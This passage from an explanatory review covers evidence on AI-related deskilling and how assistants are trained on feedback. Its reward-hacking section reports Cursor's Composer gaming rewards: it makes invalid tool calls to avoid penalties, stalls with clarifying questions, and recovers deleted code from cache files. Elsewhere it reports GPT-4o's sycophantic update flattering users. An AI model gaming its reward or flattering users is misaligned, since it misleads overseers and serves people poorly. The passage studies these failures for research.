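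How these results apply to a workplace depends on the feedback trainees would get without AI. A trainee whose colleagues correct every draft may lose valuable practice by handing the drafts to AI, while one who would otherwise get no feedback could learn more from an AI's corrections than from working alone.

The questions given to the consultants had a different weakness, because some covered general knowledge they could have had before the experiment. Knowing the chance of getting three heads in a row is weak evidence that someone could clean a dataset next month. Having the consultants repeat a small part of their task without ChatGPT would have been a better test.

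It is also hard to keep people from using AI in an unaided test. In one of Shen and Tamkin's online pilots, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Clearer warnings in a second pilot reduced this only to 25%. The researchers then switched to another recruitment site and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues relied on asking people not to use outside help. If people who had worked with AI earlier were more likely to ignore that request, their real loss would be larger than the measured one.

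### How long the effects last

Tests straight after a task can't distinguish a loss of learning from a passing reaction to losing the tool. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects they found would last for hours or days. They think AI may make unaided work feel slow by comparison. That feeling might fade overnight or grow with daily use.

The benefits in the Middlebury and cover-letter experiments persisted after a delay, which makes them more convincing as signs of learning. But results after a longer delay don't always favour AI. Besides the loss in the Turkish schools, Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who used AI for coursework had a lasting disadvantage. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes cite a 2023 programming study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues that found a gain of 0.41 standard deviations on a code-modification test a week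 later. Programming with AI therefore doesn't always lead to worse unaided results, although it did in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

Contractor and Reyes compared their own results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. This average combines very different tools. Some of the largest gains came from teacher-guided lessons or a tutor built around a course textbook, while the losses often came from chatbots that could do the practice for the student. The average is therefore a poor guide to what happens when an employee uses an ordinary chatbot to meet a deadline.

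All these experiments measured the effects of using AI for a few minutes to a few hours. They mostly show whether people learned something new. Deskilling takes longer to develop, so the evidence on it comes from workers who used AI for months, such as customer-support agents and doctors who perform colonoscopies.

### Can people tell how much they have learned?

People are poor judges of how AI affects their own ability, and they can underestimate or overestimate the benefit. At Middlebury, access to AI raised test scores but had almost no effect on how much students thought they knew. People who practised writing cover letters with AI thought they had learned about as much as the other groups, but they had learned more. In the board-game study, by contrast, players who had used the assistant later played no better unaided than the comparison group, but rated their play as more successful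 (2.95 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale).

Predictions were also unreliable. Of people who read a description of the cover-letter experiment without its results, 65% expected practising alone to teach more than practising with AI. Being allowed AI raised Middlebury students' scores on the later test by 5.1 percentage points. Students who had not been allowed it guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25 points, while students who had been allowed it guessed 3.8.

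Experience with the tool didn't help everyone judge what it could do. After their tasks, the consultants who had used GPT-4 overestimated it more than the others did. On each of four problems it couldn't solve, they put its chance of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher.

A person's opinion of the assistant can be just as misleading. One Othello player asked about general strategy but never directly for a move, and lost the assisted puzzle badly, with 19 discs. Without the assistant, the same player averaged 36, tied for the best score in the study. Yet the player called the assistant unhelpful, complaining that it tended to give general advice about limiting the opponent's options instead of naming the best move. If a developer had trained on that rating, it would have counted against the conversation.

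## What happens to workers' skills over months of AI use?

Months of AI use seem to have helped some workers learn their jobs and may have weakened skills that others already had. Customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for a few months worked faster during its outages than they had before getting it. After clinics in Poland introduced AI, their experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths when working without it, but a Norwegian study found no lasting loss. None of these studies randomly assigned people to months with or without AI, so each result has other possible explanations.

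### Customer-support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a Fortune 500 software company. The company gave many of them an assistant based on GPT-3, mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore.

Agents received the assistant at different times, so the researchers could use difference-in-differences. Access raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, found that AI sped up chats and raised ratings overall,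 but also found signs that it can disrupt top agents' work.

Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The tool's developer had given extra weight to top performers' chats when training it, so new agents were probably seeing how the best agents worked.

Those results all measure assisted performance. To see what agents could do alone, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at outages of the AI tool, which lasted from a few minutes to a few hours. Chats during outages were about 15% to 25% shorter than before the agents first used the AI. Agents who lost the tool after one month were not much faster than they had originally been, but those who lost it after three months were. Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start showed this benefit, while those who often ignored them were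 no faster.

This pattern suggests learning, but the evidence is rough. Outages were rare, and the chats that arrived during them may have differed from the usual ones. Chats were only 10% to 15% shorter when the AI was working, and it would be odd if losing the assistant made people even faster. The outage data also record only how long a chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem.

The agents also kept practising, because even on normal days the assistant made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and agents followed only 38% of its suggestions on average. Someone who hands whole tasks to an AI agent in 2026 gets much less practice.

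### Colonoscopy in Poland

An adenoma is a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and doctors who find more of them during colonoscopies prevent more cancers. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from the days without AI with those from the three months before the clinics had it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

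Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI (145 of 648). The difference is 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed in the same months. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have found fewer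 growths simply because they were busier or more tired.

The patients may have differed too. In this study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. At those rates, if a clinic's share of older patients fell from 55% to 45%, its detection rate would drop by about two percentage points with no change in its doctors' skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age group and sex and still found a decline. But they could not adjust for workload, and they did not know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

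The study had no comparison clinics without AI, which could have shown how much detection would have fallen anyway.

The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found growths in 25.3% of them, which is also below the original 28.4%, though not significantly. In randomized trials, such tools raised detection by about eight percentage points on average, so one would expect a rate above the original. Either the doctors had become worse at searching even with AI, or something else had lowered detection both with and without it.

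If AI did weaken doctors' unaided detection, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI overstate its benefit. Detection was 2.9 points higher on AI days than on other days in the same months, which suggests a gain, but it was still 3.1 points lower on AI days than in the months before AI. Trials with developers could overstate the benefit in the same way.

Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. Osmani suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, which could mean they were waiting for the marker instead of searching. Such a habit could form within weeks and disappear as quickly. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether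 the effect is real.

### Did later colonoscopy studies find the same?

The closest thing to a replication comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, with each doctor working first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whereas the Polish study counted those that found an adenoma or cancer of any size.

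| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's results changed significantly between the first and last stages. The less experienced doctors appeared to improve to 36.3%, but the improvement almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few colonoscopies in the last stage, which raised the group's overall figure.

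This doesn't refute the Polish result. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have mostly ignored it, and doctors who ignore a tool are unlikely to come to depend on it. The interval for this group also allows a fall to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

The timing also differed. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish figure is more relevant when a clinic's AI system fails for a morning, and the Norwegian figure is more relevant when a doctor moves to a hospital without AI.

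Other studies are more reassuring, but no more conclusive. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by a team that studied colonoscopies over three years, reports that detection did not decline and found no evidence of deskilling. However, the experience doctors gained in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures when they worked independently, but it covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

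### Developers who work with agents

In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 software developers in 103 projects before and after coding agents arrived. The developers reviewed code faster, in less detail and more permissively afterward, but so did a comparison group of 228 developers in projects with no agent activity. The agents therefore probably did not cause the change.

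Some of the comparison developers may have used AI without leaving a trace, so AI could still be part of the wider trend. The trend also isn't universal, since reviews became slower in the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

Agent use did seem to be linked to pull request descriptions that were 76.8% longer and to modest improvements in all three measures of testing. Coding effort stayed about the same. Awan concludes that developers did not reduce their productive effort. But AI can write descriptions and tests too, so these changes don't show that people were working harder. The study also didn't measure what developers could do without an agent, and a developer could keep up all these habits while slowly forgetting how to find a bug alone.

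### A mathematics platform over eleven quarters

The largest long-run study is of students, who are mostly acquiring skills and have fewer to lose than workers. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. If better teaching or a faster website had sped students up, it should have done so on both kinds of problem.

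Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time that college students spent learning word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no clear change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. In separate placement tests, students sped up on word problems only when unsupervised.

The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems (interval 2% to 44%). The share of correct answers would fall by less than 25%. For example, if students would otherwise have got 60% right, their odds would drop from 1.5 to 1.125, which corresponds to about 53% right.

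In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can explain both the fall and the rise. The rise is strong evidence that students used AI during unsupervised tests, but the fall under supervision could have a separate cause, such as a change in how schools teach word problems. The study did not observe AI use, and it measured study time in a different group of students from those who took the placement tests. It also compares successive groups of students, so it doesn't show what eleven quarters of AI use did to any one person.

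A working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, which Trattner cites, comes closer to that. They followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and estimate, assuming parallel trends, that students' homework scores rose after they adopted AI while their closed-book exam scores fell. Like the short trials in which people used AI on practice problems, this suggests that people can do better work with AI while learning less.

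### Which skills fade?

Researchers have studied the effects of older automation for longer. Trattner points to a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that pilots in automated cockpits got worse at skills they rarely practised. Mental skills, such as navigating and remembering procedures, declined most.

The effect on workers' skills may depend on which part of the job the tool has taken over. A doctor who uses AI during a colonoscopy still steers the instrument by hand, so she practices that skill as much as before, but she may get less practice searching the screen for polyps. A developer who supervises a coding agent still reads code every day but may rarely trace an error to its source.

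The usual remedy is to practise without the tool, as when a pilot switches off the autopilot on a routine flight. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular work or simulation with the AI turned off, and say hospitals should track performance with and without AI separately. None of the AI studies above tested how much practice is enough. The customer-support agents may have got enough unplanned practice, since they wrote many of their replies themselves.

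Practice without AI also means that doctors miss some growths. If doctors found growths in 34% of patients with AI and 28% without it, a clinic that turned the AI off one day in ten would miss growths in about six more of every 1,000 patients than if it always used AI. Practice on simulators would avoid these misses, provided the skills carry over to real patients.

### When is losing a skill a loss?

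Losing a skill does little harm if the tool does the job better and is nearly always available. Suppose AI raises a clinic's detection rate from 28% to 34%, but the doctors' unaided rate falls to 22%. The clinic's average detection rate is still higher than before as long as the AI is available more than half the time. If it is available 99% of the time, the average is 33.9%.

This argument holds only if assisted performance is better than unaided performance was before AI, and in Poland it wasn't. If AI caused the whole decline there, patients were worse off even when the system worked, so making it more reliable wouldn't have helped. The average can also hide the danger of a rare failure. A support agent who loses the assistant for an hour may keep a few customers waiting, but a pilot who cannot fly by hand when the autopilot fails may crash.

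Workers who have to check a tool's output need their skills every day, not only during failures. Suppose an AI system misses ten of every 100 growths, and a doctor who searches independently finds six of those ten, so together they miss four. If the doctor gets used to waiting for the AI's marker and now finds only three, they miss seven, even though the AI hasn't changed. Developers who approve an agent's code are in the same position, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users did worst at finding errors.

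The remaining possibility is that a tool may take over a task for good. Accountants no longer add long columns of figures by hand, and few people regret it. van de Sande and colleagues call this *skill reallocation*: people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to something else. A doctor might spend less effort watching every frame and more on making sure the camera covers the whole bowel lining. They consider this harmful only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent, faulty or misleading.

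A fall in workers' unaided scores does not seem enough to show that a workplace is worse off. Keeping up a skill that nobody will need takes time that workers could spend learning a useful one. A profession may also need only a few people who can still do the work without AI, provided the others can reach them in time.

However, it is hard to know in advance which tasks workers will never need to do again. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. Experienced workers can at least relearn what they once knew. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, the information-systems researcher who studied the accountants, worries more about future programmers who never get hands-on experience. If junior staff learn to judge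 code by writing it, a company that gives all its simple programming to AI may save money for years before it runs short of people who can check the difficult parts.

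## What feedback are AI assistants trained on today?

Judging by what companies and researchers have published, AI assistants are trained mainly on feedback that arrives within seconds to hours. Raters compare answers right after reading them, test programs check code when the assistant submits it, and users react while they are still working. None of these signals measures how much work a piece of code causes a year later, or what the assistant's user can still do without AI. Companies publish few details of their current training, so some may also use feedback that arrives later without outsiders knowing.

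| Training signal | When it arrives | A later problem it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A rater's choice between two answers | Once the rater has read both | A client finds an error in the chosen report |
| Automated tests of code | When the assistant submits the code | The next developer struggles to change it |
| A user accepts or rejects a suggested line | Within seconds | The line fails in an unusual case months later |
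| A user's reaction to an agent's edit | Usually within an hour | The user slowly forgets how to do the work alone |
| A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | After the user reads the answer | The user follows the advice and loses money |

### Human preferences

Developers of chat assistants commonly use *human preference training*. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second AI model that scores answers. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This last step is a form of *reinforcement learning*, which means training by trial and reward.

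The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a prediction of the rater's choice:

chance that the rater prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts a 73% chance that the rater will prefer A. If the rater picks B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The correction is larger than it would be if the rater picked A, because the reward model gave B only a 27% chance.

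Only the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers matters, so the scores show which answer raters would prefer, not whether either is good. If both answers contain the same error, one is still preferred. Raters also can't reward qualities they can't see. For example, a reward model trained on the coherence grades from Dell'Acqua and colleagues' brand-strategy task would have favoured polished answers even when they were wrong.

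Companies can reduce this problem by hiring experts and giving them time to check facts or run code. But even an expert with a whole day can't see how a program will hold up after fifty changes.

### Tests for code

Code is easier to judge than most writing because a computer can run it. In test-based training, the model is rewarded when its code for a programming task passes a set of tests. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that rewards based on running code were the most common. Others included rewards based on similarity to a reference solution and on preferences from people or AI models. Preference-based rewards were growing fastest.

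The survey warns against simply adding such scores together, because a high mark for readability could make up for code that doesn't work. One system it describes counts a preference score only after the code has run successfully.

The simplest test-based reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. On a hard task, the model's attempts may all fail and earn 0, so the model learns nothing about which came closest. An alternative is to reward the pass rate, the share of tests that pass. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can mislead because most tests in an established project check features that already work. If a task has 98 tests of old features and two of a new one, a model that changes nothing can score 98%.

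| Attempt (invented numbers) | Old tests passed | New tests passed | Pass rate | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 98 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| Adds the feature but breaks five old tests | 93 | 2 | 95% | 0 |
| Adds half the feature | 98 | 1 | 99% | 0 |
| Adds the feature and breaks nothing | 98 | 2 | 100% | 1 |

Leaving the code unchanged gives a higher pass rate than adding the feature with some mistakes, so a model trained on pass rate can learn to avoid making changes. Xu, Zhu and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a small Qwen3 model on real Python projects. Among attempts that changed the code, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for progress. About 58% of the positive feedback went to attempts that left the pass rate unchanged, and the model's performance soon collapsed.

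Pass rates can also mislead because they give every test equal weight. A feature with a hundred tests counts a hundred times as much as a feature with one, and easy tests can outnumber the hard ones that separate good solutions from bad.

CodeLift, the researchers' alternative, treats tests that pass and fail on the same attempts as a single test. It ignores tests that every attempt passes and gives more weight to those that few attempts pass. It also gives credit for good intermediate versions of the code. The model trained with CodeLift solved 38.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on a single attempt, compared with 34.6% after all-or-nothing training and 26.0% before either kind of training. The researchers used only one random seed to train each version, so luck may explain part of the gap.

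Even a well-weighted reward is based only on the tests that exist when the model submits its code, so a narrow fix and a general one get the same reward if both pass, as in Pan and colleagues' parse_crontab example.

Some rewards are designed with maintenance in mind. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model rewarded for code that is correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice, with extra rewards for style and communication. During training, the model started leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments. Cursor says it sometimes adds rewards to correct habits like this. These rewards may well produce code that is easier to maintain, but they are based on the code as first written, before anyone has had to change it.

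### How Cursor learns from its users

Cursor has given the clearest public account of training on real use. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a simple reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

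0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and, for example, also accounts for the suggestion's size.

The model that Cursor trained this way in 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 79 suggestions and users would still accept about 30. The benefit would then come almost entirely from fewer interruptions, and the higher acceptance rate wouldn't show that the accepted code was any better.

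In 2026, Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, its model for coding agents. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues call it "real-time RL" (reinforcement learning) in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Companies usually train coding agents in simulated projects, but users are much harder to simulate than computers. Learning from real users avoids having to guess how they would react.

Each round of training works like this:

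1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from people's work with the current version.
2. Its software turns users' responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts the model to earn more reward.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its own benchmarks to check that it hasn't become worse.
5. If the results are good, users get the new version.

A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Speed matters because the method works best when the feedback is about the version in training, not an older one that behaves differently. Most sessions are short enough that Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

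Cursor measured the results for Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare what happens.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These improvements are modest for a single update, but they could add up over many. If the change is relative and 80% of edits stayed in the code before the update, about 82% did afterwards. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues don't say whether the changes are relative, how many people took part or how long an edit had to last. The duration matters a lot here because surviving six months of active development is a harder test than surviving until the end of a session, which shows only that the user didn't reject the edit at once.

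### Reward hacking

A model can raise its training score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two cases in Composer's training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses for actions such as reading a file or running a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

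Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and an example discarded for a broken call scores 0. If Composer has a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt scores −0.4 on average (0.3 − 0.7), so a broken call scores higher. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then score −1, which is worse than the honest attempt.

In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wanted some questions, since an agent that guesses what an unclear request means can waste hours of work. But the reward never penalized asking more of them, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until editing stabilized, though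 it hasn't published the new formula.

Models can also find shortcuts in test-based training. To create tasks for Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from working programs and rewarded the model for rebuilding them so that the tests passed. The tasks were meant to teach the model to write the features itself, but according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it once worked out a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file. In another task, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Xu, Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent similar shortcuts by removing each project's change history and cutting off network access.

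Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from real use, but also easier to catch, because users who need to get work done will complain. That is true of failures users notice quickly, such as Composer's two tricks, which immediately made it less useful. If Composer had instead learned to write code that worked in the first week but became hard to change by the sixth month, few users would have complained in time. Users might not have known which edit caused the problem.

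Cursor's argument also assumes that the reward captures what users really want. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how that can go wrong.

### When users liked a worse model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's account of what happened.

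The update made several changes, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and in A/B tests the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for excessive agreement and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. It changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

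In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It has since promised to test for excessive agreement and to let testers' concerns block a release even when the quantitative results are good.

The case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. The problem was also obvious within days, which made it easier to catch than a slow loss of skill. The case does show that a training signal and an A/B test can miss the same problem if both measure user approval and users approve of answers for the wrong reason.

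### What the signals miss

For code, the clearest gap in this feedback is maintenance effort. Tests, style rewards and users' reactions may all predict it, but none of them measures the hours a team later spends on the code. Feedback can also miss errors that only show up downstream. A test can catch a wrong total in a report if someone thought to check for it, but otherwise the user may approve the report weeks before a client spots the mistake.

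Feedback also often comes from someone other than the person who bears the burden. A developer may be happy with an agent's 800-line change that takes a colleague all morning to review. Similarly, if an assistant had been trained only on employers' satisfaction, the AI-drafted job posts in Wiles and Horton's experiment could have counted as a success, even though they left jobseekers worse off.

The signals in the table at the start of this section all come from work done with the assistant, so none of them measures how well people perform without it. They could even favour delegation if people in a hurry rate finished answers above hints, as did the Othello player who complained about general advice.

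Longer tasks will delay some of the feedback. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours, and users to respond less often but judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Cursor trained a later model, Grok 4.7, largely on problems that take many hours. Judging a whole feature should reveal flaws that a single edit doesn't show. But a reward at the end of a long task makes it harder to tell which of hundreds of steps caused a failure. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added short written hints at the points where the model went wrong. Neither longer tasks nor hints give a model feedback on what happens to its code after the task ends.

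Later outcomes can still affect training indirectly. In a talk summarized in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor described how users' ratings and comments, engineers' complaints and A/B tests help the company choose new evaluations and training tasks. If a team found that an agent's code kept causing outages, Cursor could build tasks that reward more careful code or ask an AI judge to look for the same weakness. Either step depends on someone noticing the pattern and tracing it to the model, which is easier for an outage than for a gradual slowdown. Hindsight feedback is a more direct approach, in which an answer is judged after its consequences are known or simulated.

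### What companies haven't disclosed

Even Cursor's unusually detailed account may be out of date. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor is now called Grok Build. In *Introducing Grok 4.6*, Cursor lists the kinds of tasks used to train a model it released with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, but doesn't say whether it still trains on users' reactions.

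SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) adds only that the model learned from "human and synthetic reward signals" and from anonymized records of work in Cursor. That description could cover a rater's quick choice, an AI judge's score or a review of code six months later. OpenAI's 2025 account lists several factors in the company's rewards, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, but doesn't give their weights. The GPT-4o case suggests that the weights can matter as much as the choice of factors.

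Liu, Christian and colleagues assume that current assistants are optimized only for short-term helpfulness. That fits most of what companies have described, but public evidence doesn't establish that short-term helpfulness is the only thing they are optimized for. To check this, outsiders would need to know what each reward measures, how long after the answer it is given and how much it counts.

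## Does feedback collected later train a better assistant?

Later feedback trained a clearly better assistant in experiments with simulated shopping, where it was easy to check whether a purchase suited the customer. There is less evidence for consequences that take months to appear or are hard to simulate. Researchers have also rewarded AI tutors for what students can do afterwards, but mostly with simulated students. Two systems that learned from real people's results had mixed success.

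### Rating advice after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested hindsight feedback on assistants that advise shoppers. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. For a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution, it works like this:

1. The assistant answers the customer's questions. It can see a table of each television's features, but the customer can't.
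2. A larger AI model plays the customer and decides which television to buy, if any.
3. The larger model simulates what happens next, for example that the new television turns out not to have 8K.
4. Knowing the outcomes, it compares two such conversations and picks the one with the better service.
5. A training program makes the assistant more likely to answer as it did in the preferred conversation.

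Training on immediate feedback skips the third step, so the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out. That guess depends on what the assistant claimed, so a false claim can earn a better rating. With hindsight, the evaluator sees the outcome, which depends on the television itself, so lying about it no longer helps. In one test, the assistant trained on immediate feedback said two of the three televisions had 8K, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said none did.

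Liang and colleagues measured how well customers actually did with a score they call true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is:

true utility = price of the cheapest suitable product ÷ price paid

A customer who pays $1,250 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 scores 0.8. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, a small 2023 model, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

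| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from a fixed set of comparisons | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Learns from a fixed set of comparisons | Hindsight | 0.35 | +0.18 |
| Keeps writing and scoring new answers | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Keeps writing and scoring new answers | Hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, since no other result scores below zero. Yet the customers were almost perfectly satisfied, so a company that chose between these assistants by satisfaction would have picked the worst one.

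The researchers then tested two versions of a newer model, Llama 3 8B, on 200 people. Each person had a shopping task, asked the assistant about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. Buyers rated the service, learned whether the product met their requirement, then rated the service again and chose whether to return the product.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
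|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test that stopped there would have missed the difference. OpenAI's tests of the flattering GPT-4o update had a similar limitation.

Hindsight training also seems to have made the model more truthful about other subjects. On the hallucination tests in the TrustLLM benchmark, average accuracy rose from 44% to 50% after hindsight training on shopping alone. It was 43% after training on immediate feedback.

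### What a simulation can miss

The shopping results come from a case where the future is unusually easy to simulate. A table lists whether a television has 8K, and the participants, who never owned the product, learned the answer within minutes. To simulate the future of a payroll program, a model would have to predict which features the company will want next year and who will write them.

A rough simulation can still help. When Llama 2 7B simulated the consequences for its own training, true utility reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the larger model simulated them. Liang and colleagues point out that an assistant can't gain by distorting a simulation that doesn't depend on its answers. But the simulation's mistakes still affect training. If the simulator underestimates how often one brand breaks down, the assistant will learn to recommend that brand too often.

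The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues show that when an evaluator compares two options after seeing N steps of their consequences, the unseen later steps can change the difference between them by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (best − worst result in one step) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight each step gets relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and results range from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. Hindsight therefore becomes reliable eventually, but ten steps may be far too few. If each step is a month, an evaluator who sees only the first six months will miss a problem that first appears in the twelfth.

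Luck, which the shopping task left out, can also distort later ratings. For example, someone who makes money by following reckless investment advice may rate it highly. Luck should mostly average out over thousands of cases, but rare decisions may never get enough ratings for that.

### Asking real users again

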